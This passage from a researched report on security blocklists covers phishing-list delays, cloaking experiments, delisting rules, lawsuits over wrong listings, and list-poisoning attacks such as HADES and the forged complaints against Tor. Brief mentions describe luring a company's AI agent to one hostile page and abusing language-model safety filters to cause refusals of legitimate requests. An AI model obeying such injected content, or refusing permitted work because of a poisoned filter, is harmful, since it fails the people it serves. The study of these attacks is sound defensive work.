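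Sheng and colleagues (2009), in *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Blacklists*, tested 191 phishing sites less than 30 minutes old against eight anti-phishing toolbars, browser add-ons that warned users about dangerous sites. Most of the blocklists caught under 20% of the sites at the start. Twelve hours later, they caught between 47% and 83%. By then most of the danger had passed, because 63% of the phishing campaigns had lasted less than two hours. Two toolbars that used heuristics as well as a blocklist caught significantly more sites at the start.

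A test run after twelve hours would therefore have made these lists look quite good. Jung and Sit's two-month gap creates the same problem for spam. A useful measure of a list must count the visits or messages it stops, because an entry added after the attack protects nobody unless the attacker reuses the address.

### Hiding a page from the crawler

Attackers can lengthen the delay by cloaking, or showing the crawler a harmless page or an error message while showing victims the phishing page. Phishing kits often include filters that do this using clues such as the visitor's network address, location and type of browser. Doupé reports an analysis of 2,300 web-server configuration files from such kits. The files contained 1.5 million filtering rules, many of them directed at security organizations.

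In *PhishFarm* (2019), Oest, Safaei and colleagues tested how well cloaking works. With PayPal's permission, they built harmless imitations of its site and put each on a new `.com` domain. They launched 2,380 sites across preliminary tests in 2017 and a full experiment in 2018, and reported them to ten anti-phishing organizations. They then monitored whether and when the major browsers showed warnings.

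The full experiment used 1,980 sites, divided equally among six settings. One group was open to every visitor. The others admitted only mobile devices, only desktop computers in the United States, only desktop computers elsewhere, only visitors from outside a list of known crawler addresses, or only browsers that ran the page's JavaScript code. Doupé gives the overall results:

| | Open sites | Cloaked sites |
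|---|---|---|
| Crawlers retrieved the page | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| At least one browser blocked it | 49.4% | 23.0% |
| Average time to listing | 126 minutes | 238 minutes |

Cloaking halved a site's chance of being listed and nearly doubled the average delay before listing, from 126 minutes to 238. If a site earns $5 an hour, it makes $10.50 in 126 minutes, which is less than the $12 price of the domain. In 238 minutes it makes nearly $20, so cloaking alone turns a loss into a profit. Attackers did even better than this, because the averages exclude sites that no browser ever blocked, which made up 77% of the cloaked group.

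Browsers blocked only half of even the open sites, although crawlers retrieved nearly all of them and the researchers had reported every one. Better crawlers would therefore have solved only part of the problem, because operators also had to recognize the malicious pages that crawlers retrieved and get the result into every browser.

No browser blocked any of the sites whose filters admitted only mobile devices, and Safe Browsing missed all those that admitted only American desktops. A filter based on known crawler addresses worked for about the first 12 hours. The warnings in the mobile versions of Chrome, Safari and Firefox also did not work as intended, so people using those browsers were exposed even to sites already on a list.

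The results depend on how closely the test sites resembled real attacks, which Doupé calls the key assumption. Real phishing sites usually come with a lot of spam and many victims, which may help an operator notice them. The test still exposed fixable faults. After the researchers disclosed them, anti-phishing organizations got better at detecting several kinds of cloaking, and protection on phones came closer to protection on desktops.

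### The life of a campaign

For *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest and colleagues worked with a large financial company to study real phishing attacks and their victims. Many phishing pages load images or scripts directly from the website they imitate, and some send victims to that website afterwards. These requests appear in the real company's records, so the researchers could see who had visited a phishing page and when.

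From October 2018 to September 2019 they recorded 4.8 million victims, using data on 404,628 distinct phishing addresses. An average campaign went as follows:

- **Hour 0:** the first victim visits the page.
- **Hour 9:** an anti-phishing organization detects the attack.
- **Hour 16:** browser warnings reach their peak.
- **Hour 21:** the last victim visits.

About 62% of the victims' visits came before detection, so even instant warnings after detection could have prevented only the remaining 38%. At least 7.42% of the visitors gave up their login details and later suffered a fraudulent transaction.

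Campaigns varied widely around these averages. The largest tenth accounted for 89.13% of the victims, and some of these attacks stayed online for up to nine months on a single hacked domain, deceiving tens of thousands of people. Their operators had little need to change addresses because they had found ways to keep the page working despite the lists. In the cost model, they had increased the hours until listing so much that the price of an identity hardly mattered.

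The study covers one company's customers and only those phishing pages that made requests to outside sites, about 39% of the known phishing hosts that imitated the company. Its data omit pages that copied every image to their own server. The 21-hour average is not directly comparable to Sheng and colleagues' finding that most campaigns ended within two hours, because a few very long campaigns can raise an average substantially.

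Later tests repeated the experiment with newer evasion methods. For *PhishTime* (2020), researchers found real phishing sites that browsers had failed to block, copied their methods in harmless sites, and launched 2,862 of these in six rounds over nine months. Doupé also presents results from *CrawlPhish* (2021), by Zhang, Oest and colleagues, on cloaking by code that runs in the visitor's browser. The share of phishing sites using it rose from 23% in 2018 to 34% in 2019. In one test of 150 sites that required an action from the visitor, Chrome and Opera blocked none, and Edge blocked 21.

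These results come from occasional research projects, so a list could get worse between studies without its users knowing. In *Phish Farm Block List Latency Monitoring*, the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry consortium, has proposed continuously measuring how quickly browser lists respond. The group warns that evasion methods used by a few criminal groups can quickly spread to the rest.

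### What lists cost the attacker

The lists missed many fresh sources, but they still made bulk abuse considerably harder. Ramachandran and Feamster write that blocklists had all but ended spam sent through open relays, one of the main problems of the late 1990s. Spammers switched to infected computers and, occasionally, to hijacked routes. Access to infected computers was fairly easy to buy and not prohibitively expensive, but open relays had been free.

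Lists also require very little work from the defender, since each check takes a mail server only one short query. If the server refuses 80% of a spammer's messages, the spammer has to send five to deliver one. In the cost model, this reduces earnings from $5 an hour to $1, so the profit on a $12 domain over 16 hours falls from $68 to $4. A list with large gaps can therefore remove most of the profit from an attack that depends on volume.

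That reasoning is much weaker when an attacker has one valuable target. Someone who wants a particular company's agent to read one hostile page doesn't need to deliver millions of messages, and the page has to stay off the lists only until the agent opens it. Pooled reports also help little, because no earlier victim has reported the page.

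## 2006–2025: wrongly listed senders and sites, and how they got off the lists

Delisting matters most to honest parties, because a business whose customers know its address can't easily switch to a new one. An attacker who can buy a new domain for $12 seldom tries to get an old one off a blocklist. Honest parties can wait for the entry to expire, ask the operator to remove it, pay a fee if the operator charges one, or sue.

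### Four ways off a list

By 2012 more than 700 public DNSBLs were running, with very different removal policies. Lewis and Sergeant wrote RFC 6471 as a guide to good practice for operators and the administrators who use their lists. They ask operators to publish their criteria for adding and removing entries, follow them, and record the reasons for each entry. Operators may withhold details that would help spammers, such as the location of spam traps (addresses that exist only to catch spam). The guide records the consensus of a research group and nobody enforces it, so an operator who ignores it risks little more than losing users.

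Lewis and Sergeant recommend that listings expire unless the reason for them persists. Expiry helps people who have cleaned an infected machine or taken over a spammer's old address, even if they never learn of the listing. It also gives an abuser the address back, and how much that is worth depends on how fast the operator notices new abuse. If the operator takes *d* hours to relist an address and each listing lasts *T* hours, an abuser who never stops can use the address unlisted for *d*/(*d* + *T*) of the time:

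| Listing lasts | Operator relists after 1 hour | Operator relists after 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4% | 40% |
| 7 days | 0.6% | 9% |
| 30 days | 0.1% | 2% |

An operator who detects abuse within an hour can let entries expire after a day with little risk. A slower operator needs listings of several weeks to get a similar result, and an innocent new owner of the address may stay listed for all that time. Lewis and Sergeant therefore suggest very short listings for fast automated lists, but accept very long ones for the domains of proven bad actors. In their experience, entries on some automated lists are also more likely to be wrong the longer it has been since the last detection.

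The second way off a list is to ask the operator. Lewis and Sergeant want operators to offer a private way to request removal, to answer within two days and never later than seven, and to make sure their own list doesn't block the request. For lists that detect abuse quickly, they favour "no questions asked" removal, in which the operator removes any address on request and relists it if the abuse resumes. This corrects mistakes immediately and prevents disputes. Because abusers can also ask, operators limit how often they grant requests and make anyone who exploits the policy wait longer before another removal.

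Some list operators accept removal requests only from people who can prove that they control the address or domain. This stops strangers from interfering with an entry, but it is a poor test of honesty because a phisher can easily prove ownership of a domain they registered. Customers who share their provider's address also can't make a request themselves and have to persuade the provider to do it. Lewis and Sergeant advise against such restrictions in most cases because of the work involved.

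Paid removal is the most contested route. Some operators have demanded a fee or a charitable donation before removing an entry. A charge makes repeated removals more expensive for an abuser, much like the entry fee in Friedman and Resnick's model. Lewis and Sergeant do not object to charging the administrators who use a list, but they write that charging the people on it "steers perilously close" to extortion or a protection racket. They forbid fees for removal or faster handling, and recommend that administrators avoid lists that charge such fees. Virus Bulletin's *New RFC describes best practices for running DNS-based lists* (2012) put the advice to avoid these lists directly under its headline.

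The low price of a new domain is also an argument against charging for removal. If removal costs $50 and a new domain costs $12, an abuser will buy the domain, and only people who can't easily change their address will pay the fee. If removal costs $5, the abuser can pay it too. Whatever the fee, an operator who earns money from removals has less reason to avoid wrong listings.

### e360 v. Spamhaus, 2006–2011

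A lawsuit is the slowest and most expensive route off a list. e360 Insight, a company in Wheeling, Illinois, run by David Linhardt, advertised other firms' products by email. Spamhaus put the company and Linhardt on its Register of Known Spam Operations, a list of senders that at least three internet providers had thrown off for breaking their terms of use. Ripple (2007), writing for the federal appeals court in Chicago in *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project*, dates this to December 2003, but the trial judge, Kocoras (2010), dates the first listings to 2006 in *e360 Insight, LLC et al v. Spamhaus Project, The*.

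e360 maintained that no provider had ever expelled it and that Spamhaus had ignored its complaint. In the account that Spamhaus (2011) gave after the case, e360 hid behind a changing set of shell companies and sent much of its spam through hijacked PCs.

Osborne Clarke's *Spamhaus blacklisting unleashes US whirlwind* dates the suit to 21 June 2006. e360 claimed defamation and interference with its business. Spamhaus, a British non-profit, had the case moved from a state court to a federal one and filed an answer with fourteen defences, including that the court had no authority over it. A month later its lawyer asked to withdraw the answer and leave the case, because Spamhaus wanted to take no further part. The judge asked, "Do they want to lose?" and the lawyer replied that Spamhaus knew the risk. The judge entered a default, which makes a defendant liable without a trial because it has stopped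 contesting the claims. Spamhaus later said it had received conflicting legal advice.

On 13 September the judge awarded e360 the full $11,715,000 it had requested, relying on a sworn statement by Linhardt. The award included $2,465,000 for lost contracts with three customers and $9,250,000 for the lost value of the business. Linhardt had calculated the lost value by multiplying 45 million email addresses by 25 cents and subtracting the $2 million he thought the company was still worth. The 25 cents came from another company's asking price for a database it owned outright. There was no evidence that anyone had paid that price, and e360 rented most of its addresses.

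The judge also issued an injunction barring Spamhaus from listing e360 unless Spamhaus could show by "clear and convincing evidence" that e360 had broken US law. Spamhaus also had to display a notice for six months that e360 was not a spammer.

Spamhaus refused to comply, as Leyden reported for The Register. e360 then asked the court to take away Spamhaus's domain name and to stop third parties from using its technology, but the judge told it to submit a narrower order. The new draft would have required ICANN, which coordinates internet names, or Tucows, the domain's registrar, to suspend `spamhaus.org`. Mail servers that looked up senders under that domain would have lost the list, though none of their owners was a party to the case. ICANN replied, in a statement reproduced in CircleID's *ICANN Issues a Statement on the Spamhaus Case*, that it had neither the ability nor the authority to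 suspend a domain.

The judge rejected the draft on 19 October. He explained in his order in *e360 Insight vs. The Spamhaus Project* (US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2006) that ICANN and Tucows were independent bodies outside the case, and that a suspension would have cut off all of Spamhaus's lawful activities under that name as well as the disputed listing.

In 2007 the appeals court upheld the default, because Spamhaus had knowingly given up its defences, but threw out the damages award and the injunction. Judge Ripple explained that the default established only that the listing was false when Spamhaus made it. e360 was not entitled to "a free pass for all time", and new evidence could justify a new entry. Spamhaus's own test for listing a sender was whether it had violated providers' terms of use. The injunction had replaced that test with whether e360 had broken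 US law, which Spamhaus had never alleged.

The trial judge, Kocoras, then had to determine how much e360 had lost. Linhardt repeatedly failed to appear for questioning under oath. After missing a court deadline, e360 named sixteen new witnesses and raised its claim to $135 million. Kocoras excluded the witnesses and the increase. e360 was asking for $122 million when the trial opened in March 2010 and $30 million by closing argument. Kocoras found that the company had made less than $332,000 in profit over its entire five years.

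Linhardt's estimate of the blocked mail was also flawed. He assumed that any domain that had returned even one error message mentioning Spamhaus had blocked all of e360's mail for the entire year. But people at 19 of the 100 domains he counted for 2006 had received e360's advertisements and acted on them, and those 19 domains held more than half of the addresses in e360's active records. The judge awarded $27,000 for one month's payments from three lost customers, plus $1 for each of the two remaining claims.

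Both sides appealed. At the hearing, Judge Posner called the case "totally irresponsible litigation" (quoted in Balasubramani, *Seventh Circuit Awards e360 a Whopping $3 in Damages Against Spamhaus*). In September 2011, the Seventh Circuit reduced the award to $3 because the $27,000 was revenue and e360 had not shown how much of it would have been profit (Hamilton, 2011, *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project*). By then e360 had been out of business for more than three years.

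Spamhaus announced a victory, but because of the default, no court examined whether e360 belonged on the list. An honest company would also have had trouble proving its losses. As Hamilton noted, Spamhaus gave its list away without recording who used it, so its staff were unlikely to know how much of e360's mail those users had blocked.

### What a filter maker may call a rival's product

Makers of security software face similar suits from companies whose programs they block. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects these makers when they help users restrict material that is violent, sexual or "otherwise objectionable". Zango, which offered free videos and games to people who agreed to view advertisements, sued Kaspersky for blocking its software. In *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc* (Rymer, 2009), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states,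 applied Section 230 to filters and ruled for Kaspersky.

*Anti-Spyware Company Protected by 47 USC 230(c)(2)*, a commentary by the law professor Goldman, welcomed the freedom the ruling gave security companies. A blocked company could not use the courts to change its classification, but most reputable security vendors had their own procedure for correcting errors. One of the judges, Raymond Fisher, was less comfortable and warned that a broader immunity could "pose serious problems".

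Enigma Software's dispute with Malwarebytes raised one of those problems, because both companies sold security software. According to the court in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc*, quoted in Tushnet (2019), neither company flagged the other's products during their first eight years as competitors. In late 2016 Malwarebytes widened its definition of a "potentially unwanted program" to include any program that it said users did not seem to like. Its software immediately began flagging Enigma's most popular products, SpyHunter and RegHunter.

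In the Ninth Circuit's *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the judges held that "otherwise objectionable" does not cover software that a company objects to for anticompetitive reasons. They distinguished Zango's case and let Enigma's continue. The trial court dismissed it again, this time on the grounds that Malwarebytes's labels were opinions. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit reversed most of that decision too, and treated the labels differently:

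- **"Malicious" and "threat"** are closer to statements of fact when a security company applies them to a competitor's software. A product either contains malicious files or it doesn't, so the competitor can sue for false advertising if the label is untrue.
- **"Potentially unwanted program"** remains an opinion. As Tushnet (2023), in *The fact/opinion divide*, records, this was the one label on which the court upheld the dismissal.

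The dissenting judge said the ruling sent "a chilling message" to security companies, according to *9th Circ. Revives Lanham Act Suit As Dissent Raises Red Flag* (Eslinger, 2023). After the ruling, a company unsure about a rival's program might leave it unflagged, even if it is harmful. Goldman's *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity* also strongly criticizes the decision.

Malwarebytes then argued that it had published its definitions of "threat" and "malicious", so a reasonable customer would not take the labels to mean malware. Tushnet (2024), in *Is a free trial version "commercial speech"?*, reports that the trial court disagreed. Enigma had alleged that hundreds of its users complained after seeing the labels. Lewis and Sergeant treat publishing criteria as a list operator's first duty, but doing so did not protect Malwarebytes when ordinary readers could take its labels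 to mean something worse.

In the western states, then, a filter maker can fairly safely call a rival's product "potentially unwanted". Calling it "malicious" or a "threat" is risky without evidence that would stand up in court, and the filter maker can't count on immunity if the rival plausibly alleges an anticompetitive motive. These rulings decided only which claims could go forward, so they didn't settle whether Malwarebytes had labelled Enigma's products wrongly. A company that, like Zango, doesn't compete with the filter maker still has little chance of winning. The distinction between fact and opinion would probably matter for agents too, since "this page contains prompt injection" is a claim that someone can check.

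### The morning Google marked the whole web as harmful

Some wrong listings have nothing to do with the listed site. On Saturday 31 January 2009, someone at Google entered a single slash, "/", while updating its list of harmful sites by hand. In that file, a slash stands for every web address. eWeek's *Human Error Caused Google Glitch* reports that from 6:30 to 7:25 a.m. Pacific time, almost every search result carried the warning "This site may harm your computer". Anyone who clicked on a result got a warning page instead of the site.

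Google found the error quickly and restored the previous version of the file. Virus Bulletin (2009) reported that the error lasted about 40 minutes. Google distributed its updates in stages, which is probably why the error lasted 55 minutes overall but less for any one user. According to AP (2009), Google apologized to users and to the owners of the sites it had mislabelled.

The effect was the same as in March 2008, when ORDB reported every address as listed, but Google's staff were watching the list, while most of ORDB's users were not. The operator could have prevented the error by first checking the update against a few sites that should never be listed, just as administrators test a DNSBL with 127.0.0.1. Lewis and Sergeant later recommended safeguards against accidentally listing reserved addresses. They also want operators to delete even slightly doubtful entries in bulk when something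 has gone wrong, and to tell users about it.

The owners of the mislabelled sites didn't have to do anything, because the mistake was obvious. An owner has a much harder time getting a wrong listing noticed when it affects only one site.

### Immich and the listing that came back

Immich is an open-source alternative to Google Photos that people install on their own servers. In early October 2025, Chrome, Firefox and other browsers that use Safe Browsing began showing a full-page red warning on every site under the project's domain `immich.cloud`. Visitors could bypass the warning by opening the details and clicking a small link, but in practice the sites were unavailable to almost everyone. Rasmussen (2025) gives the team's account in *Google flags Immich sites as dangerous*.

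The addresses that Google listed as harmful were preview sites, temporary copies of Immich that the developers create to test proposed changes. In its notice, Google said that such pages tried to trick visitors into installing unwanted software or revealing personal information. Rasmussen guessed that the previews might have looked like imitations of Immich's own demonstration site. That is plausible, because everyone who installs Immich gets a similar login page on a different domain, and a phishing campaign looks the same from outside. Some users also reported warnings on their own installations.

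The warning covered the whole domain, including the team's internal tools. The server that supplied Immich's map images was on the same domain but appeared to keep working, because programs fetched the images in the background and no browser showed a warning page.

The team waited a few days for the warnings to go away and then used the official procedure:

1. A member of the team signed in to Google Search Console, Google's service for website owners, which requires a Google account.
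2. The team read the list of flagged addresses and requested a review. The form warned that asking without having fixed the problem would make later reviews slower.
3. As there was nothing to fix, the team explained that it owned the domain and that the flagged sites ran its own product.
4. A day or two later, Google accepted the explanation and removed the warning.

The review removed the entry, but the warning returned as soon as the developers created another preview site. Rasmussen thinks that Google's crawler found the new address on GitHub, where the project posts a link to each preview, and classified it as deceptive again. The team decided to move the previews to a separate domain, `immich.build`, so that another listing would not affect the project's other sites. It's FOSS blamed the listing on a faulty security setting in *Safe Browsing Flags Open Source Photo App Immich Web URLs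 as Dangerous*, but added after hearing from the team that the certificate errors it had seen came from the move away from the old addresses.

The honest project therefore moved to a new domain, as a phisher does after being listed. The review took a day or two, which is quick by Lewis and Sergeant's standard, but the team had no way under the procedure to prevent the same mistake from happening again after it was corrected.

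Google tells visitors to flagged pages that its lists are imperfect and may misidentify a safe site. A few weeks before the Immich case, it wrongly listed Australian domains belonging to SendSafely, a file-transfer company. Pingoru's *SendSafely incident* (2025) records that disruption as lasting 12 hours and 46 minutes. These two cases don't show how often Safe Browsing makes mistakes, because small sites rarely publish accounts of being listed.

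### The dispute over political fundraising mail in Gmail

US Republicans have complained for years that Gmail sends their fundraising appeals to the spam folder. In October 2022, the Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google. According to the Ninth Circuit's summary (2026), the RNC alleged that Google had diverted its emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September 2022. MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive RNC Suit Against Google Over Spam Filters* reports that the RNC cited a North Carolina State University study in which Gmail marked about 68% of Republican campaign emails as spam and 8% of Democratic ones. The RNC also said the diversion stopped after it sued.

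Google denied any political motive and said the same algorithm handled mail from the Democratic National Committee and everyone else. In court, its lawyer asked why anyone trying to discriminate against the RNC would do so on only one or two days a month. He also said, according to Courthouse News, that users mark messages as spam when they have had enough of a sender. When a judge pointed out that the problem had disappeared once the RNC sued, he answered that Google had been working with the RNC on a solution throughout.

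The 68% and 8% figures show that Gmail treated the two parties' mail differently, but not why. A filter that learns from complaints will send more of a party's mail to spam if that party writes more often or to less willing recipients, even if nobody at Google has a preference, and the harm to the campaign is the same whatever the cause.

The courts never held a trial on the evidence of bias. The first decision, discussed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Rejects RNC's Lawsuit Claiming Google Discriminatorily Treated RNC's Email as Spam*, relied on Section 230, which the judge read as protecting good-faith attempts to block spam. The trial court later rejected that defence but still dismissed the case, because the RNC's claims did not meet the requirements of the state laws it sued under.

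The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 16 January 2026. The RNC had argued that Gmail was a common carrier, a business such as a railway that must serve everyone on equal terms. According to *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (Goldman, 2026), the judges found this "an imperfect fit" for email. Like most senders on a blocklist, the RNC wasn't a user of the service that filtered its mail, so it also had trouble claiming to be a mistreated customer.

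Meanwhile, a second dispute had arisen over an outside blocklist. On 30 June 2025 the consulting firm Targeted Victory told Google that Gmail was marking emails from WinRed, a Republican donation platform, as spam. Eleven weeks later, on 15 September, Google stopped using a popular spam blocklist because the list was wrongly flagging emails. *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026) reports this and a study by Cameron Ellis of the University of Iowa and Lars Powell of the University of Alabama. Ellis and Powell found that first-time donations through WinRed were 75% below normal across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo during those weeks. In an earlier episode, from February to April 2025, first-time donations fell by 83% on Outlook alone.

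If all three competing companies were using the same faulty list, that could explain the simultaneous drop without any political bias at Google. Google would still be responsible for the eleven weeks, because it would have chosen to rely on the list and could have stopped at any time. Lewis and Sergeant assign that responsibility to whoever acts on a listing.

The estimated loss is less certain than the drop. Ellis and Powell counted 142,126 missing first-time donations over the two periods and valued them at $117 million, or about $823 each. That is a lot for a first gift by email, so the total depends heavily on how much they expected each missing donor to give.

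Google has since moved towards an allowlist. It tried exempting campaigns from its spam filters in 2022 but ended the experiment in early 2023. In August 2026 it announced a permanent version, the Gmail Verified Sender Program, to start on 8 September, less than two months before the midterm elections. According to *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* (Greenwood, 2026), a campaign, party or political committee must register with the Federal Election Commission or a state or local election authority, and pass identity and background checks by a non-profit called Campaign Verify. It may use only one verified address per domain, and it breaches the policy if recipients mark more than 0.3% of its messages as spam over 14 days.

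A Republican fundraiser quoted by Greenwood called the change "long overdue" and spoke of years of censorship. Google said the programme would connect people with mail they want while leaving them in control of their inboxes. In *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political*, Horne (2026) took the recipients' side and expected more unwanted appeals. The complaint limit is meant to prevent that, but a committee that sends a million messages in two weeks can draw 3,000 spam reports and still stay in the programme.

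## 2006–2025: attacks that put innocent parties on a blocklist

Google's stray slash and the Immich warning were the list operator's own mistakes, but an outsider can also cause a wrong listing on purpose. Operators see little abuse directly, so they rely on user reports, votes and mail sent to spam traps. All of this evidence comes from outsiders, so someone who wants a rival's website or mail server blocked can try to produce evidence against it. This is called list poisoning. The attacker needs no access to the victim's systems because the list's users do the blocking. Liska's 2002 warning about SPEWS described an early version of this attack.

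### Allergy attacks on automatic filters

In the early 2000s, worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) spread faster than people could respond. Researchers therefore built systems that picked out suspicious messages in a network's traffic and wrote a filter rule for whatever those messages had in common. Chung and Mok showed in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (2006) that an outsider could get such a system to write a rule against ordinary traffic, so that the network's filter would block legitimate visitors. They called this an allergy attack.

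They tested the idea on a system called Autograph, using recorded traffic, and analysed eight other systems on paper. Under every workable setting, at least eight of ten attempts made Autograph produce rules that would have blocked requests for pages on their own department's website. They traced the fault to the way these systems based rules on text that suspicious messages shared, without establishing that the text had any part in an attack.

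In a later paper, Chung and Mok argued that testing each new rule against a store of normal traffic doesn't stop more advanced allergy attacks, given characteristics that normal traffic commonly has. The test discards any rule that would block some of the stored traffic. One difficulty is that normal traffic changes, so a store of last week's requests contains none for a page that will be published tomorrow. The check that would have caught Google's slash has a similar limit, because it protects only the sites that the operator thought to include.

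*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes similar attacks on language models, in which attackers use a safety filter's false positives to make a model refuse legitimate users' requests.

### Voting on PhishTank

Chung and Mok's targets were programs, but people who judge reports can also be misled. Anyone can submit suspected phishing sites to PhishTank and vote on other people's submissions, and PhishTank publishes those that enough voters confirm. Moore and Clayton, in *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites* (2008), analysed 200,908 addresses that users submitted between February and September 2007.

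About 3,800 people cast 881,511 votes, but 25 moderators cast 74% of them, and most users voted only a few times. The usual argument for crowd decisions, that many honest opinions outweigh a few bad ones, fails when a single very active participant can cast thousands of votes.

PhishTank's users also mislabeled some sites as phishing when there was no sign of an attack on the voting. Moore and Clayton found 39 such false positives that PhishTank later reversed. Thirty were legitimate banking or commercial sites, including eBay's main address, and the other nine were scams of a different kind. Unanimous votes were sometimes wrong too, accounting for 12 of the 42 decisions that PhishTank reversed in either direction.

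Moore and Clayton expected attackers to accuse legitimate sites of phishing, vote for such accusations, and vote that real phishing sites were harmless. They distinguished selfish attackers, who only want to protect a few phishing sites, from those who want to discredit PhishTank. They didn't show that either kind was active. Users with poor voting records voted on the same sites nearly ninety times more often than chance would predict, but Moore and Clayton thought honest people were probably making the same mistakes.

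Simple countermeasures did badly against the data:

- **A cap on each user's votes** would silence the volunteers who do most of the work, and an attacker could avoid it with a Sybil attack.
- **A minimum record of correct votes** would prove little. About 97% of submissions really were phishing, so a user could build a good record without examining any of them.
- **A ban on users with many errors** would hit the busiest contributors. The top submitter also had the most invalid submissions, 578.
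- **A ban on users whose error rate exceeds 5%** would exclude 44% of all submitters and 5% of the valid reports.

PhishTank's developers said they already gave more weight to users with accurate records. Moore and Clayton's best suggestion for a suspected attack was to ignore the crowd and rely only on the moderators. This would protect the list, but PhishTank would temporarily give up the openness that was its purpose.

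### Forged complaints against Tor

In October 2024, an attack of this kind targeted Tor, a network of volunteer-run servers, called relays, that hides who is visiting which website. *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), a post on the Tor Project's blog, reports that hosting companies began receiving complaints on 20 October that Tor relays were scanning other people's machines for weaknesses. Someone else was sending the traffic, with forged return addresses that made it appear to come from Tor.

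Some security services send complaints automatically when they detect a scan, and hosting companies often act on them. A few relays went offline temporarily, and some companies suspended volunteers' accounts or blocked the central servers that keep the list of relays. The Tor Project believed the attacker wanted to get these Tor addresses onto blocklists. Tor's users did not notice the attack. Investigators found the source and had it shut down on 7 November, but the volunteers still had to persuade their hosts to restore their accounts.

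SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network* reports that many of the complaints came from a single service, WatchDogCyberDefense, which began work on recognizing forged addresses after a relay operator urged people to ignore its reports. Nobody has established who was behind the attack. Even with its connections, Tor needed 18 days and outside help to stop it. A small business with one mail server would probably have struggled to learn why its host was complaining.

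### The HADES study

The Tor attacker forged traffic that appeared to come from the relays. Li, Lu and colleagues, in *HADES Attack* (2025), showed that real mail can also get an innocent server blocklisted. They first measured how many mail servers use blocklists, because a poisoned list does harm only if servers act on it.

Coremail, a Chinese email provider with more than 20,000 business customers, supplied Li and colleagues with 190 million bounce messages from June 2022 to September 2023. A mail server returns a bounce message when it rejects mail, and the message often includes the name of the blocklist responsible. Li and colleagues identified 307,244 domains that rejected mail using lists from 29 operators. The true number is higher, since some bounce messages don't include the blocklist's name.

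Spamhaus supplied 288,514 of these domains, or about 94%. Its nearest competitor, SpamCop, supplied 15,825. (Li and colleagues give Spamhaus's share as 90.06%, but that figure counts a domain once for each operator it uses.) Of the 100 domains that received the most mail from Coremail's customers, 53 used a blocklist, and all 53 used Spamhaus. Across the whole sample, 295,550 domains relied on only one list, despite long-standing advice to consult at least two. Microsoft's Outlook service handled mail for 61% of the domains, so part of this concentration probably reflects Microsoft's choice. The sample covers only domains that Coremail's customers wrote to.

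#### The field test

Blocklist operators keep their spam traps secret and assume that any server that sends mail to one is sending spam. Li and colleagues found that outsiders could recognize many of the traps. The assumption then fails, because an outsider who knows a trap's address can cause someone else's server to send mail to it. A mail server sends messages for many people, and the blocklist operator has no record of what they intended.

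For ethical reasons, the researchers attacked only their own servers and domains, which they rented from Alibaba with its permission. Fourteen of the 29 operators listed them, the fastest within three minutes and the slowest within 24 hours. Most entries expired after 7 to 30 days, but SpamCop repeatedly added and removed the address over three days. Three operators also listed domains named as the sender in messages that failed standard sender-authentication checks, so a domain could be listed even if its owner had sent no mail.

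The test servers were new, and a blocklist operator might treat an established server more leniently. Li and colleagues doubted that age mattered much, because operators often list old and prominent servers too. An accident at Coremail supports their view. On 6 February 2023, its customers sent 1,690 messages to Spamhaus traps, and other mail servers rejected 476,108 of Coremail's messages because of Spamhaus listings, about 25 times the daily average of 18,847. Mistyped addresses were the most common reason that customers' mail reached traps.

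#### Well-known mail servers

Li and colleagues estimated how many important servers were exposed without attacking any of them. They reasoned that if a server appeared on a blocklist, it can't have been on the operator's list of exempt servers at the time. They collected the addresses of 50,987 servers that send mail for popular websites and email providers, and checked them against the blocklists every 12 hours for two months. Of these, 39,201 (77%) appeared on at least one operator's blocklist. Spamhaus listed 8,826 (17%), including some that belonged to Gmail, Hotmail and Yahoo.

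The 77% figure is an upper estimate of the practical danger because it includes listings by small operators whose lists few mail servers use. An operator may also exempt a server after listing it by mistake once, and large providers can send through other machines when one is listed. However, about half of the popular domains had fewer than 20 sending servers, so a handful of wrong listings could disrupt much of their mail.

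#### Removal, and fees of up to $500

Most operators let a victim ask for early removal, but six made it difficult. One offered no removal on request. Another, Justspam, required the address to be absent from 14 other popular lists, so a victim of several false listings would have to clear the others first. Uceprotect, Spfbl and Backscatterer charged fees of up to $500.

Lewis and Sergeant compared removal fees to extortion in 2012, and list poisoning strengthens their objection. Uceprotect and Spfbl were among the 14 operators that the researchers misled. A misled operator can charge the victim to remove an entry that an attacker caused. Many operators also keep repeat offenders listed longer or refuse them early removal. If an attacker causes a new listing every week, the victim looks like a repeat offender.

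#### Registries that delete listed domains

A listing normally blocks mail, but it can also take a website offline. The registry that runs a domain ending such as `.online` or `.xyz` can disable any domain under that ending. In June 2024, Li and colleagues began following 219,961 newly registered domains. Within a month, 7,019 of them had appeared on blocklists, and registries had disabled 398 of those.

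The share of listed domains that registries disabled varied widely by ending. Under 11 endings it was more than half, and under four of those it was 100%. Under others it was below 10%. The 11 endings belong to four registries, which together run 51. Some of these registries acted within about a day and others within about five, while the domain listings in the field test took at least seven days to expire. A registry could therefore disable a wrongly listed domain before its listing would have expired. Li and colleagues didn't test this on an innocent domain, and many of the disabled domains were presumably abusive.

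#### The operators' response

Li and colleagues reported the weakness to all 14 operators, and five had acknowledged it by publication. Spfbl promised a fix. SpamCop and Mailspike confirmed the problem but said cost made it difficult to defend against. Gbudb and Surbl accepted that the weakness could do harm but said it didn't affect them significantly.

The researchers suggested that some operators see themselves as suppliers of information and regard rejecting mail as the recipient's decision. This is the "opinion" argument from the 1990s, and here it weakens operators' incentive to check evidence. A false listing harms the victim and the recipient, while the operator pays for any improvement. About 94% of the domains in the study used Spamhaus, so those recipients also had little practical experience of choosing between operators.

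### Defences, and what each one costs

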